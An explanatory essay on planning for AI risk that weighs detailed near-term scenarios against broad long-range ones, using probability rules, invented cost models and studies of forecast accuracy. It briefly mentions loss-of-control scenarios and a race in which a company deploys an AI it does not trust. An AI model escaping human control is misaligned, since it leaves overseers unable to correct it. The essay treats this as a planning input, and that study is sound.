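# Scenario Detail and Forecast Horizon in Planning for AI Risk

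## What scenario detail and forecast horizon mean

Planning for AI risk means deciding in advance how to prevent, contain or recover from harm that artificial intelligence may cause. Nobody knows what form that harm will take, so planners work from descriptions of possible futures. Some describe a few near events in detail, and others outline conditions many years away. Suppose an official can fund only one project. She can pay for a plan against a single incident in the spring of next year, in which a criminal group uses an AI agent (a program that carries out long tasks by itself) to break into software that a dozen hospitals share, and their laboratory systems stay down for ten days. Or she can spend the same money over ten years on general readiness, hiring people who can test new AI systems and keeping spare capacity in hospitals and power supply for emergencies, whatever their cause.

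British ministers face a version of this choice. In February 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether the government would add scenarios of losing control of AI to its National Risk Register, the public list of the most serious risks to the country. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the minister Dan Jarvis replied that the government keeps all the register's risks under review, and that the 2025 edition refers to AI as a chronic risk, a continuing problem that does damage over years. A loss-of-control scenario would look more like an acute risk, a sudden event that emergency services can rehearse.

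### The terms

A scenario describes how events could unfold, with or without a probability. A forecast always includes a probability, and someone can score it later. The hospital incident becomes a forecast once an analyst gives it a 5 per cent chance of happening before the end of next year.

People often confuse scenarios with forecasts because the same kind of narrative can serve as either. Britain's public health agency, UKHSA, writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each hazard in its risk assessment. This describes the worst plausible version of the hazard, and the agency states that it is not a prediction of what is most likely. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), by contrast, wrote that they aimed for predictive accuracy in *AI 2027*, a story, with specific dates, of AI companies building machines that surpass humans. *AI 2040*, a later scenario from the same group,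 the AI Futures Project, recommends an international deal that the group does not expect, then predicts what would follow if governments signed it. Readers therefore need to know whether a scenario was meant as a prediction before they judge it by whether it came true.

Specificity is the number of separate details in a scenario, such as actors, causes, dates and sizes. "An AI-assisted cyberattack disrupts health care" has very few. The official's incident has at least six: the attacker, the tool, the way in, the number of hospitals, the season and the length of the outage. Writers can include many details without being confident in them. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the 2027 story, said in episode *50* of the podcast AXRP (2026) that the team made itself choose one goal for its fictional AI systems, though it gave that goal a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent. A single detailed scenario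 told in order, like theirs, is called a storyline, while several contrasting outlines that planners use together are called a scenario set.

The forecast horizon is the time between making a forecast or scenario and the events it describes. Lead time is how long a measure takes to prepare before anyone can use it. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the American research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) illustrate the difference with job losses. A government can wait for employment and wage figures before it starts paying support, but it needs to set up the programmes in advance, because unemployment insurance, retraining places and benefits that follow workers between jobs take years of legislative and administrative work. Suppose that work takes four years, and economists can describe a wave of job losses in useful detail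 only one year ahead. A government that waits for those details before starting the work will finish three years late.

Preparedness is the ability to prevent, contain or recover from a harm, whether or not anyone predicted it. A hospital that can run its laboratory on paper for ten days is prepared for a computer outage of that length, even if nobody there imagined an AI agent causing it.

The last term is deep uncertainty, a state in which experts cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model that would produce them. The definition in RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* also covers disagreement about how to value the possible outcomes. This matters to the official because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, two people who accept identical forecasts can still choose differently if they differ in what they want or in how much risk they will bear. The Government Office for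 Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which officials wrote to help UK departments plan, uses a stronger definition, in which even the range of possible outcomes is unknown and more data cannot resolve the uncertainty. That seems too strong for AI as a whole, because tests of current models narrow the range of what next year's models might do, though they narrow the range for 2035 much less.

### Two dimensions

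The official's hospital plan is detailed and near-term, while the general readiness project rests on a vague and distant picture. Detail and nearness are separate properties, though they are easy to confuse, and planners already produce scenarios in all four combinations.

AI companies write detailed, near-term threat scenarios that trace how a certain kind of attacker could misuse a model they are about to release. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* also covers near-term emergencies, but in less detail, estimating the likelihood and impact of each. New items in July 2026 included a mass IT outage and a cyberattack on water infrastructure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. The late chapters of *AI 2027*, written in April 2025, extend to 2030 and still specify who makes a deal with whom and which weapon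 kills most people. The Government Office for Science also looks to 2030, but it describes five "deliberately broad" futures and gives no likelihoods for them.

| | Detailed | In outline |
|---|---|---|
| **Near** (up to about two years) | An AI company's threat scenario: one kind of attacker, one model, the steps that lead to harm | A short entry in the UK government's risk register: a mass IT outage |
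| **Far** (about three years or more) | The late chapters of *AI 2027*: particular events in order, up to 2030 | The Government Office for Science's possible worlds of 2030: AI progress slows, continues or takes off |

Three or four years would count as the short term in most fields of public planning, but at least one AI capability has changed greatly in less time. The Government Office for Science cites measurements by the evaluation group METR of the length of software task that leading models could finish about half the time. That length rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, a 180-fold increase in under two years on one type of task. A scenario for 2030 has to cover about twice that period.

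The grid also shows which comparisons are fair. If the official finds a company's threat scenario more useful than the five worlds of 2030, she cannot tell whether its detail or its nearness made it more useful. She has to compare scenarios within a row to learn about detail and within a column to learn about distance. Most arguments over the merits of "concrete" and "long-term" planning compare scenarios on the diagonal, which differ in both detail and distance, and so confuse the effects of the two.

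### Why planners usually trade one for the other

Most planning happens on the diagonal because a scenario for next year can borrow its details from the present. The companies, hospitals and staff already exist, and many trends will hold for another twelve months. *AI 2027* relied on this for its first two years, mostly by extending straight-line trends in computing power, algorithmic improvement and test scores. It then includes a note that its uncertainty rises substantially after 2026, partly because those years are further away and partly because AI begins to speed up AI research in the scenario, so each error in the forecast feeds into the next step. In the scenario, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to beating every human at every task during 2027. *AI 2027* estimates that this change could plausibly run up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about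 ten weeks to five years.

The same authors run a tabletop exercise in which participants play governments and companies and decide what to do next. It begins in April 2027 in the story because, according to AI Futures Project's *About Us*, this is the last period that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". After that point, they expect major governments to consider extreme moves, and the players supply the details.

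Surprises cause a subtler problem. AXRP's interview with Lifland includes a small example: suppose each month brings a 3 per cent chance of some extraordinary event. A writer who always picks the likeliest outcome will leave the event out every month. Yet over 24 months, if the months are independent, the chance of at least one such event is

1 − 0.97²⁴ ≈ 0.52,

or slightly better than even. A long storyline made only of likely steps is therefore too calm to be realistic. The writer has to put in some surprises, and any particular surprise is probably wrong. Lifland thought his team had included too few, while noting that each one hands critics an easy target.

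A long, detailed story also takes work to keep up to date. By the time the team published, the lead author's median estimate for the arrival of human-level AI had moved later than the date in the draft. The computing figures were easy to change, but Lifland told AXRP that moving the main events to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a great deal of rewriting, so the team made few such changes. The Government Office for Science avoided this work by describing broad outcomes in 2030 instead of following individual models, whose details could soon be out of date.

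Detailed scenarios of the distant future have drawbacks, but Kokotajlo and colleagues defend them on the grounds that claims about the future are often frustratingly vague, and that writing out the whole course of events made them notice questions and connections they had missed. Concrete claims also let others check years later who was right. These are serious advantages for thinking about the future and scoring forecasts, but they do not make the distant details any more likely.

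The trade-off is also less rigid than the grid suggests. The Government Office for Science encourages policy teams to use its broad futures as a common baseline and write more specific stories for their own fields. A health department could place the hospital outage inside two or three of the five worlds and see which parts of its plan still work in each. The department would then have detail where it has expertise, without having to rely on one version of 2030.

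### Three meanings of "better"

People who argue about whether detailed scenarios of the near future or outlines of the more distant future lead to better preparedness tend to mean different things by "better," and the answer depends on which meaning they use.

Forecasters judge forecasts by their accuracy. To measure it, analysts collect many forecasts, wait, and compare the stated probabilities with what happened. This works well for questions that resolve within months but badly for the arrival of human-level AI, which has not happened, so nobody has a score for predicting it. Sarma and colleagues also warn that skill on short, well-defined questions may not carry over to long, vague ones. Scenarios without probabilities cannot be scored this way at all.

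For a planner, "better" means a plan with fewer gaps, clearer responsibilities, or measures that hold up when conditions change. Accuracy is only of limited help here because, as Sarma and colleagues observe, a decision-maker who knows that an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening still knows little about whether a given action would change that chance. A detailed scenario can be useful because it exposes a plan's weak points. In what the AI Futures Project calls "scenario scrutiny", a planner tries to write a plausible, detailed story in which a policy succeeds, and the difficulty of doing so shows where the policy fails. Judges can rate the resulting plans or count the problems that participants found, but a high rating doesn't establish that a plan will get the staff and money it needs.

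For the public, what matters is less harm when an emergency comes. In the official's case, that would mean fewer patients with delayed treatment and fewer days without a laboratory. This is the hardest of the three to measure, because serious emergencies are rare and nobody can observe how the same emergency would have gone with a different plan. A useful forecast can also look less accurate if it helps prevent the emergency, as when an analyst gives the hospital attack a 60 per cent chance and the official's plan then stops it.

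Most of the available evidence concerns accuracy or the quality of plans, and linking those to harm takes a further argument. Sarma and colleagues argue that planning for harder scenarios often produces tools that also work in easier ones. This is plausible, and the paper-based laboratory is an example, but they present it as a lesson of experience and don't estimate how much harm it avoids. They also recommend investments that are useful in many futures, such as the expertise to evaluate AI systems, over those that suit only one timeline. That advice doesn't resolve the official's dilemma, because a very specific scenario may persuade a hospital to buy backup equipment that works in any outage, while a vague one may lead a ministry to fund something that is of no use in any future.

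A direct test would give comparable organisations scenarios that were either near or distant and either detailed or in outline, let them prepare with equal budgets, and compare the damage when real emergencies came. Using all four combinations would separate the effect of detail from that of distance. Such a study may exist, perhaps in disaster management or defence, but Kokotajlo and colleagues and the Government Office for Science, who produced the two best-developed AI examples, do not cite one when they defend their methods. Kokotajlo and colleagues draw an analogy with the US military's gaming of a conflict over Taiwan, and point to a 2021 scenario in which one of them foresaw American export controls on AI chips. That prediction is some evidence of accuracy, though it comes from one unusually successful author. The Government Office for Science points to departments' wide use of its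 earlier scenarios and regular demand for them. This demand suggests that planners find the scenarios helpful, but it does not show that their plans improved.

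## What probability and decision theory say about detail and distance

A planner can work out part of the answer by reasoning, without a trial that compares scenarios directly. Probability theory limits how likely a detailed scenario can be. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, connects that likelihood to the value of a plan.

### The conjunction rule

Suppose the official from the hospital example thinks that criminals may break into the hospitals' shared software next year (call this A), and that they will use an AI agent to do it (B). Every future that contains both A and B also contains A, but some futures contain A without B. The chance of both is the chance of A multiplied by the chance of B given A:

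P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) ≤ P(A)

Adding a detail B to a scenario A multiplies the scenario's probability by the probability of B given A. Because that factor cannot exceed 1, the addition either lowers the probability or leaves it unchanged, which is known as the conjunction rule. The probability stays the same only if B is certain to accompany the rest of the story. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) point out in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* that the rule holds whether or not the events are independent. Details that fit together well therefore lower the probability by less, but they never raise it.

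The cost builds up quickly. Take a storyline of ten steps, each 80 per cent likely given that all the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107,

or about 11 per cent. A reader could accept every step as it came and still be wrong to expect the ending. The result also depends heavily on the figure for each step: at 90 per cent the whole story has a 35 per cent chance, and at 70 per cent it has less than 3.

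People often judge a more detailed story to be more likely. In his essay *Burdensome Details*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky recommends checking each detail separately by asking how the writer knows it. He also suggests adding up improbability in bits, where a detail with a one-in-two chance adds one bit and a detail with a one-in-sixteen chance adds four. A step with an 80 per cent chance adds only about a third of a bit, which helps explain why a writer can include ten of them without noticing how improbable the whole story has become.

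Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps can also make an event look far too unlikely, a mistake Yudkowsky later called the "Multiple-Stage Fallacy". He gave the example of the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave him a 50 per cent chance at each, and arrived at about 2 per cent overall. After Trump cleared the first four, Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance that he would clear the last two, while prediction markets put it at 74 per cent. A candidate who has cleared four hurdles is probably stronger than the forecaster had assumed, so Silver should have used higher chances for the later hurdles, given success at the earlier ones. Yudkowsky adds that people forget alternative routes to the same outcome, and that anyone reluctant to give a stage a probability as high as 95 per cent can push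 any event towards zero by listing more stages.

Jeff Kaufman, whose own multi-step estimate Yudkowsky had criticised, replied that his figures were already conditional and that he wanted to see more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. His objection is reasonable, because the multiplication is exact if the inputs are right, and one surprising nomination cannot prove that 2 per cent was a bad estimate. In an AI storyline, the probability of each step should likewise be conditional on the earlier ones. If AI companies do automate most of their programming by the date in the story, a reader should become more confident about the next few steps. A critic who multiplies ten separate, unconditional doubts will therefore underestimate the probability of the whole story.

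### The futures in which a plan helps

A plan can usually succeed even if parts of its scenario don't come true, because there may be a great many futures close enough to the scenario for the plan to work.

Climate researchers faced this distinction when they argued about whether to attach probabilities to scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions. *Methods to Address Uncertainty in Forecasting Future Values* (2013), a background note from Carnegie Mellon's Center for Climate and Energy Decision Making for a workshop there, describes such a scenario as a single line through a space of possible futures. An exact line has zero probability, as does a height of exactly 170 centimetres to infinitely many decimal places, but a region around the line has a positive probability. The note shows these regions as cones that start at the present and widen because uncertainty grows with the forecast horizon.

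Some invented figures show how large the difference can be for the official. Suppose five unrelated causes could each take down the hospitals' laboratory systems for up to ten days next year: an attack by criminals with an AI agent, a faulty software update, a power failure, a flood, and the collapse of a supplier. If each has a 4 per cent chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.96⁵, or about 18 per cent. The detailed storyline requires the AI-assisted attack (4 per cent) to happen in spring (a quarter of such attacks), hit a dozen hospitals (half of those), and cause an outage close to the full ten days (a fifth of those), which has a 0.1 per cent chance.

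Procedures for running the laboratory on paper would help in all of the 18 per cent. Software that detects AI agents would help in up to 4 per cent, whatever the season. Neither plan depends on the 0.1 per cent, so the storyline's improbability is not a reason to dismiss them. A plan's value is the harm it would avoid in each future, multiplied by that future's probability and added up over all futures. Only the details a plan relies on affect this sum, and the conjunction rule applies to them in full.

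A probability-weighted average requires futures that do not overlap; otherwise the planner counts some outcomes twice. The Government Office for Science's five worlds of 2030 are not mutually exclusive, since the Office expects the real future to contain elements of each. A department can therefore ask how a plan fares in each world, but it cannot assign each a fifth of the probability and average the results.

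### A small model of match and lead time

The following model combines detail and distance, using invented numbers. The official can afford only one of two measures, which cost the same.

The specific measure avoids 100 units of harm if the threat arrives in roughly the form that the scenario describes, and nothing otherwise. Call that a match. The general measure avoids only 30 units, but does so in half of all futures, so its expected value is 0.5 × 30 = 15. Let the chance of a match, for a threat *t* years away when the official commits the money, be

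0.4 × 0.7ᵗ.

A scenario for the immediate future thus has a 40 per cent chance of being close enough, and each further year removes 30 per cent of what is left. The specific measure's expected value is 100 times that chance, or 28 units for a threat one year away, 19.6 at two years and 13.7 at three. The two measures have the same expected value when 40 × 0.7ᵗ = 15, at about 2.75 years, and the specific measure is worth more for nearer threats.

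If the specific measure takes four years to build, the official must choose it at least four years before the threat arrives. At four years, the chance of a match is 0.4 × 0.7⁴, or 9.6 per cent, so the specific measure has an expected value of 9.6, which is lower than that of the general measure. Two years before the threat arrives, the scenario will be good enough to justify the specific measure, but she will not have enough time left to build it.

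The answer reverses easily when the assumptions change:

| Change to the invented numbers | Specific measure wins up to | Value at four years: specific | Value at four years: general |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.75 years | 9.6 | 15 |
| Chance of a match falls 10 per cent a year instead of 30 | 9.3 years | 26.2 | 15 |
| Specific measure avoids 200 units | 4.7 years | 19.2 | 15 |
| General measure works in a quarter of futures | 4.7 years | 9.6 | 7.5 |
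| General measure works in four-fifths of futures | 1.4 years | 9.6 | 24 |
| Chance of a match starts at 20 per cent | 0.8 years | 4.8 | 15 |
| Specific measure also avoids 10 units when there is no match | 5.5 years | 18.6 | 15 |

The last row matters most for choosing real projects. To match the general measure at four years, a specific measure needs to avoid only about 6 units in the futures it was not designed for. Backup laboratory equipment would probably avoid that much, but a filter tuned to one criminal group's tools might not.

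The model also overstates the value of the general measure by assuming that it is ready whenever the threat comes. The official's general readiness project takes ten years. If its benefits build up evenly over that time, it would be worth only 6 units after four years, and the specific measure would be worth more until about 4.8 years. General measures are not always quick to put in place, and training people to test AI systems may take longer than buying a particular defence.

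In the original comparison, the specific measure is worth choosing if the chance of a match exceeds 15 per cent. The ten-step storyline has only an 11 per cent chance of matching, so the measure isn't worth choosing. But if the measure would work whatever happened in the last two steps, only eight steps have to hold, and the chance rises to 0.8⁸, or about 17 per cent. Removing the two unnecessary conditions from the plan would change the decision without any improvement in forecasting.

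### Waiting for information, and acting too late

Scenarios improve as events get closer, so the official might keep her money and decide later. Economists call the ability to wait a real option, and its value can be large. Jinhua Zhao's *Real Options and Environmental Economics* gives an example. A project costs $84 and will pay either $5 or $15 a year for ever, with equal chances. At a 10 per cent interest rate, the average of $10 a year is worth $100 today, so investing now yields an expected gain of $16. If the planner waits a year, she learns which payment she will get. She drops the project if it is $5, and gains $66 if it is $15. Half of $66, discounted by one year, is $30, almost twice the expected gain from investing now.

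All of that advantage comes from learning. If the year brought no new information, waiting would only postpone the $16 and reduce its value to about $14.50. The example also assumes that the opportunity will still exist after a year. If a year's delay might make the project useless, waiting is better only while the chance of that is below about 47 per cent, the point at which the expected $30 falls to $16. If a defence takes four years to build and the threat is four years away, a year's delay is certain to make the defence useless.

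*Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck 2006) describes two opposing forces in pollution policy. Money spent on scrubbers for a power station cannot be recovered if the pollution turns out to be harmless, which favours waiting, but damage to an ecosystem may be permanent, which favours acting early. Greater uncertainty strengthens both forces, so uncertainty alone is not an argument for delay. The decision depends on how fast the uncertainty will shrink and which mistake a later government could undo.

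Some AI harms could leave little time between the first clear evidence and the damage. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) gives the example of a flaw in a widely used automated trading tool. Regulators who step in before losses appear must act on limited information, but if they wait to learn more, intervention may no longer work. Sarma and colleagues describe a common argument, based on such cases, that governments should plan for advanced AI to arrive early because being underprepared would be worse than being overprepared. They also describe the reply that premature rules do harm that is hard to measure, such as preventing research from starting, and that a planner can justify almost any precaution by pointing to a large enough catastrophe. The reply seems right about open-ended spending. It is weaker against inexpensive measures that take a long time to prepare,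 because these often won't be available at all unless work starts early.

Li Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) shows how to derive a lead time from the size of the safety problem. In Gan's model, an AI company divides its computing power among customers, research that makes its models stronger, and safety research. In a numerical scenario that draws on the AI Futures Project's judgments, the final model's monthly hazard of catastrophe would be about 57 times the permitted ceiling without any safety knowledge. Even if the company put all its computing power into safety research, each halving of the hazard would take 2.9 months, so meeting the ceiling would take about 17 months. The regulator allows 30 months for the whole development. If safety research were half as productive as assumed, the work would take more than 34 months, and the company could not meet both limits.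 Nobody has measured that productivity, so the regulator has to set the rules before knowing whether the company has time to meet them. Gan finds reasons to do some safety research later, when it may be more productive and its results have less time to become outdated, but later research does nothing to reduce the hazards that come before it.

Twelve years earlier, the philosopher Toby Ord had weighed the same considerations in an essay for the Global Priorities Project. He called the first "nearsightedness", meaning that the further away a threat is, the harder it is to see its form or the best way to tackle it. He thought specific research on a distant risk could plausibly have less than a tenth of the value it would have later, and that general-purpose resources such as money, skills and political influence would keep their value better. He set this against "serial depth", the fact that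 some work must be done in stages, one after another, as builders cannot start a skyscraper's tenth floor before its ninth.

Ord advised concentrating on general resources for the next decade and leaving more of the specific work until afterwards. He assumed that most of the risk from AI lay 25 to 35 years away, based on a survey whose median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. By early 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues, some credible forecasters expected such systems within one to four years. If the systems are that close, the same reasoning favours much more specific work. Ord's guess of a tenfold loss of value over 25 years also works out at about 9 per cent a year, which is slower than the loss in the invented model. At that rate the specific measure would stay ahead for more than ten years. The official's choice may therefore depend more on how quickly scenarios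 go out of date than on any principle about detail.

She can also decide in stages. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of companies adopting AI, adds a third option to acting and waiting, which is to run a cheap pilot so that the company learns about its own organisation before making the large decision. The official could divide the four-year measure in a similar way. If the first two years go on contracts, staff and legal powers that any version would need, she has to pick a particular threat only two years ahead, when the specific measure is worth 19.6 units and beats the general one. The total lead time is still four years, but only two of them depend on detail. The paper also repeats a warning from earlier research that a staged plan is an option only if the planner can limit the loss and will make a real decision at the next stage, which rules out a project that ministers would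 find too embarrassing to cancel.

A pilot can also teach planners things they would not learn by waiting. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) distinguishes learning by waiting, which delays a technology's benefits, from learning by doing, which risks scaling up something dangerous until it can no longer be withdrawn. It recommends that regulators set an adaptive cap on how fast a technology can grow. Preparations usually carry less risk than the technology itself, and trying them can reveal problems quickly. For example, a hospital that runs its laboratory on paper for one afternoon may discover that half the staff cannot read the forms.

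### Detail as a test of the plan

The best theoretical argument for detail is that it helps planners notice missing steps. A plan, like a scenario, is a chain of steps. If six things have to go right and each has a 90 per cent chance, the plan works about half the time. If it leaves out a seventh necessary step, it may fail in every future. Someone who has to write what happens on each day of the outage will probably notice the gap, but someone reading a one-line summary will not.

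The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes how writing a detailed scenario changed the team's real policy priorities. The team was drafting a story in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development before either has an AI that outperforms the best human programmers. They realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology for checking that both sides were complying, and that much of this technology did not exist. They therefore added a crash programme to develop it earlier in the story, and changed their own priorities as well. This finding would hold even if every date in the story were wrong, because the verification technology has to be ready before the agreement and takes time to develop. The detail revealed a long preparation that an outline had hidden, which is a reason to write some detailed scenarios of distant events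 even when they are poor predictions.

The AI Futures Project also asks whether each actor in a story is following its own interests. A proposal for an international agreement may rest on the unstated assumption that countries racing to build AI will stop looking for ways around it. One reader of the post objected that some leaders act on impulse, so a story full of rational governments could mislead too. The post allows for exceptions if the writer explains them.

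A rough calculation, again with invented numbers, illustrates what this kind of checking could be worth. Suppose the general measure, earlier given an expected value of 15, has a 40 per cent chance of containing a hidden flaw that makes it useless. Its true expected value is then 9. If writing a detailed storyline exposes the flaw half the time, and the official can then repair it, the expected value rises to 12. She gains 3 units even if nothing in the storyline ever happens. The conjunction rule therefore does not settle the matter, because it limits the storyline's probability and the gain does not depend on that probability.

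The gain from a detailed scenario is more doubtful when a plan fails because of something specific to that scenario. A missing step or a contradiction in a plan will usually cause trouble in many futures, but a failure in one particular future matters only in proportion to how likely that future is. For example, the AI Futures Project imagines a race in which a company must either deploy an AI it does not trust or lose its lead, and finds that a liability law would not help in that situation. It accepts that liability could work well against criminal misuse, where courts would still be there to enforce it. The project names fixation on a single scenario as perhaps the biggest risk of its method and recommends writing several. Tversky and Kahneman similarly argue that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but mislead people who use them as the main way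 to estimate probabilities.

### What the model leaves out

In the invented model, the official must spend everything on one measure. In practice, the first part of a budget often buys the most benefit. If half the money bought 70 per cent of each measure's benefit, and the benefits added up, splitting the budget at four years would yield 17.2 units, more than spending it all on either measure.

The model also depends on averaging harm. Pindyck warns against this when damage is slight up to some unknown threshold and severe beyond it. A hospital that keeps 30 per cent of its laboratory running might handle every urgent test, or it might fall just short of what its emergency department needs. No one knows the true chance of a match either, or whether a general measure would help in half of all futures. Under deep uncertainty, planners can use methods such as robust decision making to look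 for plans that perform tolerably across many sets of assumptions.

A larger omission is that plans change what happens. If the hospitals close one way into their software, some criminals will look for another. Suppose half of those who would have used the blocked route succeed elsewhere. At two years, the specific measure's value then drops from 19.6 to 9.8, below the general measure's. Deterrence works in the opposite direction, since attackers who expect a quick recovery may not attack. The Government Office for Science leaves British policy out of its scenarios so that departments can test policies against them. That gives every department the same baseline, but a policy big enough to alter the course of AI would also change the conditions in which it has to work.

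A published forecast can change the outcome it predicts, even before anyone adopts a plan. Sarma and colleagues use the example of Moore's Law, which began as an observation about the growing number of components on a chip. Chip companies then used it as a shared schedule, and Gordon Moore called it more or less a "self-fulfilling prophecy", since any company that didn't keep to it would fall behind. Predictions that powerful AI will come soon may attract money and talent and so bring it sooner, or they may prompt regulation that slows it down. Predictions that it is far off may encourage complacency.

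Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend forecasts that are conditional on a choice. The official would ask how likely a successful attack is if the hospitals close this entry point, and how likely it is if they leave it open.

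## How forecast accuracy changes with the horizon

The official's choice between a specific and a general measure depends on how quickly scenarios go out of date. In the invented model, the specific measure remained the better choice for less than three years at a loss of 30 per cent a year, and for more than nine years at a loss of 10 per cent. Neither rate comes from data. Records of real forecasts offer some evidence about the true rate, but most of those forecasts concern single events a few months away, and very few extend ten years or more ahead.

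### How to score a forecast

The most common measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between a forecaster's probability *f* and the outcome *x*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (*f* − *x*)²

Suppose an analyst gives a 20 per cent chance that an attack will close the hospitals' laboratories this year. She scores (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if that doesn't happen and (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if it does. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25 on every question. A single score is weak evidence of skill, so researchers average over many forecasts.

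Even a low average score can mislead when events are rare. If something happens in 12 per cent of cases, a person who answers 12 per cent every time will average 0.12 × 0.88, or about 0.11, without knowing anything about individual cases. A fair comparison between horizons therefore measures each score against the score this base-rate strategy would get on the same questions.

That person would also be perfectly calibrated, because calibration only requires that events given a 12 per cent chance happen about 12 per cent of the time. A planner can use calibrated probabilities without adjusting them, but they may not help her tell dangerous cases from safe ones. Researchers measure that ability with the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to a randomly chosen event that didn't. A score of 0.5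 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

### The last year before an event

The Good Judgment Project, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped lead, collected thousands of people's forecasts of world events for IARPA, a research agency serving US intelligence. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), by Luke Muehlhauser of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, reproduces a chart from one of the project's unpublished reports. The chart plots AUC against the time left before each question closed.

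About 375 days before a question closed, regular forecasters did roughly no better than chance. Superforecasters, the small group with the best records, did substantially better than chance and were about as accurate at 375 days as at 125. Just before closing, both groups were nearly always right. So over this range, the forecaster's skill mattered at least as much as the horizon. Muehlhauser thought the results were compatible with accuracy declining fairly slowly beyond a year, but the project could not test this because most of its forecasts were made only one to six months ahead.

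Forecasts improve near a question's closing date partly because less time remains for the event to happen. Suppose attackers have a constant 0.1 per cent chance of success each day, and a forecaster estimates the chance that they will succeed by 31 December. With a year to go, the correct estimate is 31 per cent, which has an expected Brier score of about 0.21. With 30 days left and no successful attack so far, the correct estimate is 3 per cent and the expected score improves to 0.03, although she knows no more about any single day. Charts of accuracy against time to closing can therefore exaggerate how quickly forecasting ability declines at longer horizons.

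### Five, ten and 25 years

Tetlock wrote that the accuracy of the experts in his research declined toward chance five years out, and many people repeat this as a general limit on forecasting. Muehlhauser looked at the scores behind Tetlock's claim and found smaller differences between short and long horizons than he had expected. Some much longer forecasts from the same research came due in 2022.

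Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored long-range forecasts collected in 1988 and 1997 in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2024). In 1988, 13 people estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power and carry out a verifiable test within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people did the same for a slightly different list of 21. They also judged 40 possible border changes, through secession, war or negotiation. Some participants were specialists (four on nuclear weapons in 1988, eleven in 1997, and nine on borders), and the rest were highly educated generalists.

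The researchers chose subjects that change slowly and left out countries that nobody expected to build nuclear weapons, such as Iceland. Over 25 years, 12 per cent of the nuclear questions and 23 per cent of the border questions ended in a change. The table gives the average Brier scores.

| Subject | Forecaster | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | Base-rate strategy | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
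| | Generalists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| | Specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Border changes | Base-rate strategy | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| | Generalists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| | Specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

Specialists predicted the spread of nuclear weapons more accurately than generalists, even 25 years ahead. They gave an average probability of 72 per cent to the candidate countries that became nuclear powers in that time and 9 per cent to those that did not, while generalists gave 52 and 13 per cent. When specialists gave a probability above 50 per cent, they were wrong 23 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for generalists, so their advantage did not come simply from raising more alarms.

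Expertise made no measurable difference to forecasts of border changes. At a 25-year horizon, specialists gave an average probability of 37 per cent to the changes that happened and generalists gave 41 per cent, while both gave 14 per cent to those that did not. Errors on border changes grew about two and a half times as fast with each extra year as errors on nuclear weapons.

Tetlock and colleagues suggest that specialists had firmer knowledge to work with in nuclear proliferation than in border politics, because the engineering needed for a bomb follows well-defined scientific principles. They think a few questions might reproduce much of the specialists' judgement: whether the country has an active weapons programme, whether it sees a threat to its existence, and whether alliances could reassure it or sanctions or aid could persuade it to stop. A weapons programme also takes years and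 leaves signs. One participant wrote in 1997 that North Korea was five to ten years away from a bomb, and it tested one in 2006.

Averaging several people's forecasts improved accuracy at every horizon and helped most at 25 years, which suggests that much of the error in distant forecasts is random. Forecasters also tended to raise their probabilities too little as the period grew longer. If the risk stays constant, a 20 per cent chance over five years implies 36 per cent over ten and 67 per cent over 25. Most people who started at 10 per cent or more gave lower figures for the longer periods than this rule implies. A planner can at least check whether a 25-year estimate is consistent with the five-year one.

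The study is small, and its design favoured the forecasters. Tetlock and colleagues say that they picked questions on which long-range forecasting had a reasonable chance of succeeding, and that critics can call the period placid. All the successes on the nuclear questions came from three countries. Participants spent about a minute on each country and had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, so someone who thought an event had a 4 per cent chance had to enter 0 or 10. About 65 per cent of all answers were zero.

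In 1997 the participants also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years. Nuclear specialists said 11 per cent on average and generalists 18, so the specialists scored better when no such attack came. If a nuclear war had broken out in the first ten years, the specialists would have scored worse, averaging 0.85 across their 10- and 25-year forecasts against 0.73 for the generalists. A forecaster who gives low probabilities to rare disasters will have an excellent record until one occurs, so that record is a poor reason to skip preparations.

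### Why distant questions can look easier

The public forecasting websites PredictionBook and Metaculus hold far more forecasts than any academic study of long horizons. *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, by the pseudonymous analyst niplav, compared roughly 45,000 forecasts from each. On any one question, people generally became more accurate as the resolution date approached, but this pattern almost disappeared when niplav pooled all the questions. Longer-range forecasts were then very slightly worse on Metaculus (the correlation between horizon and Brier score was 0.02) and very slightly better on PredictionBook (−0.02).

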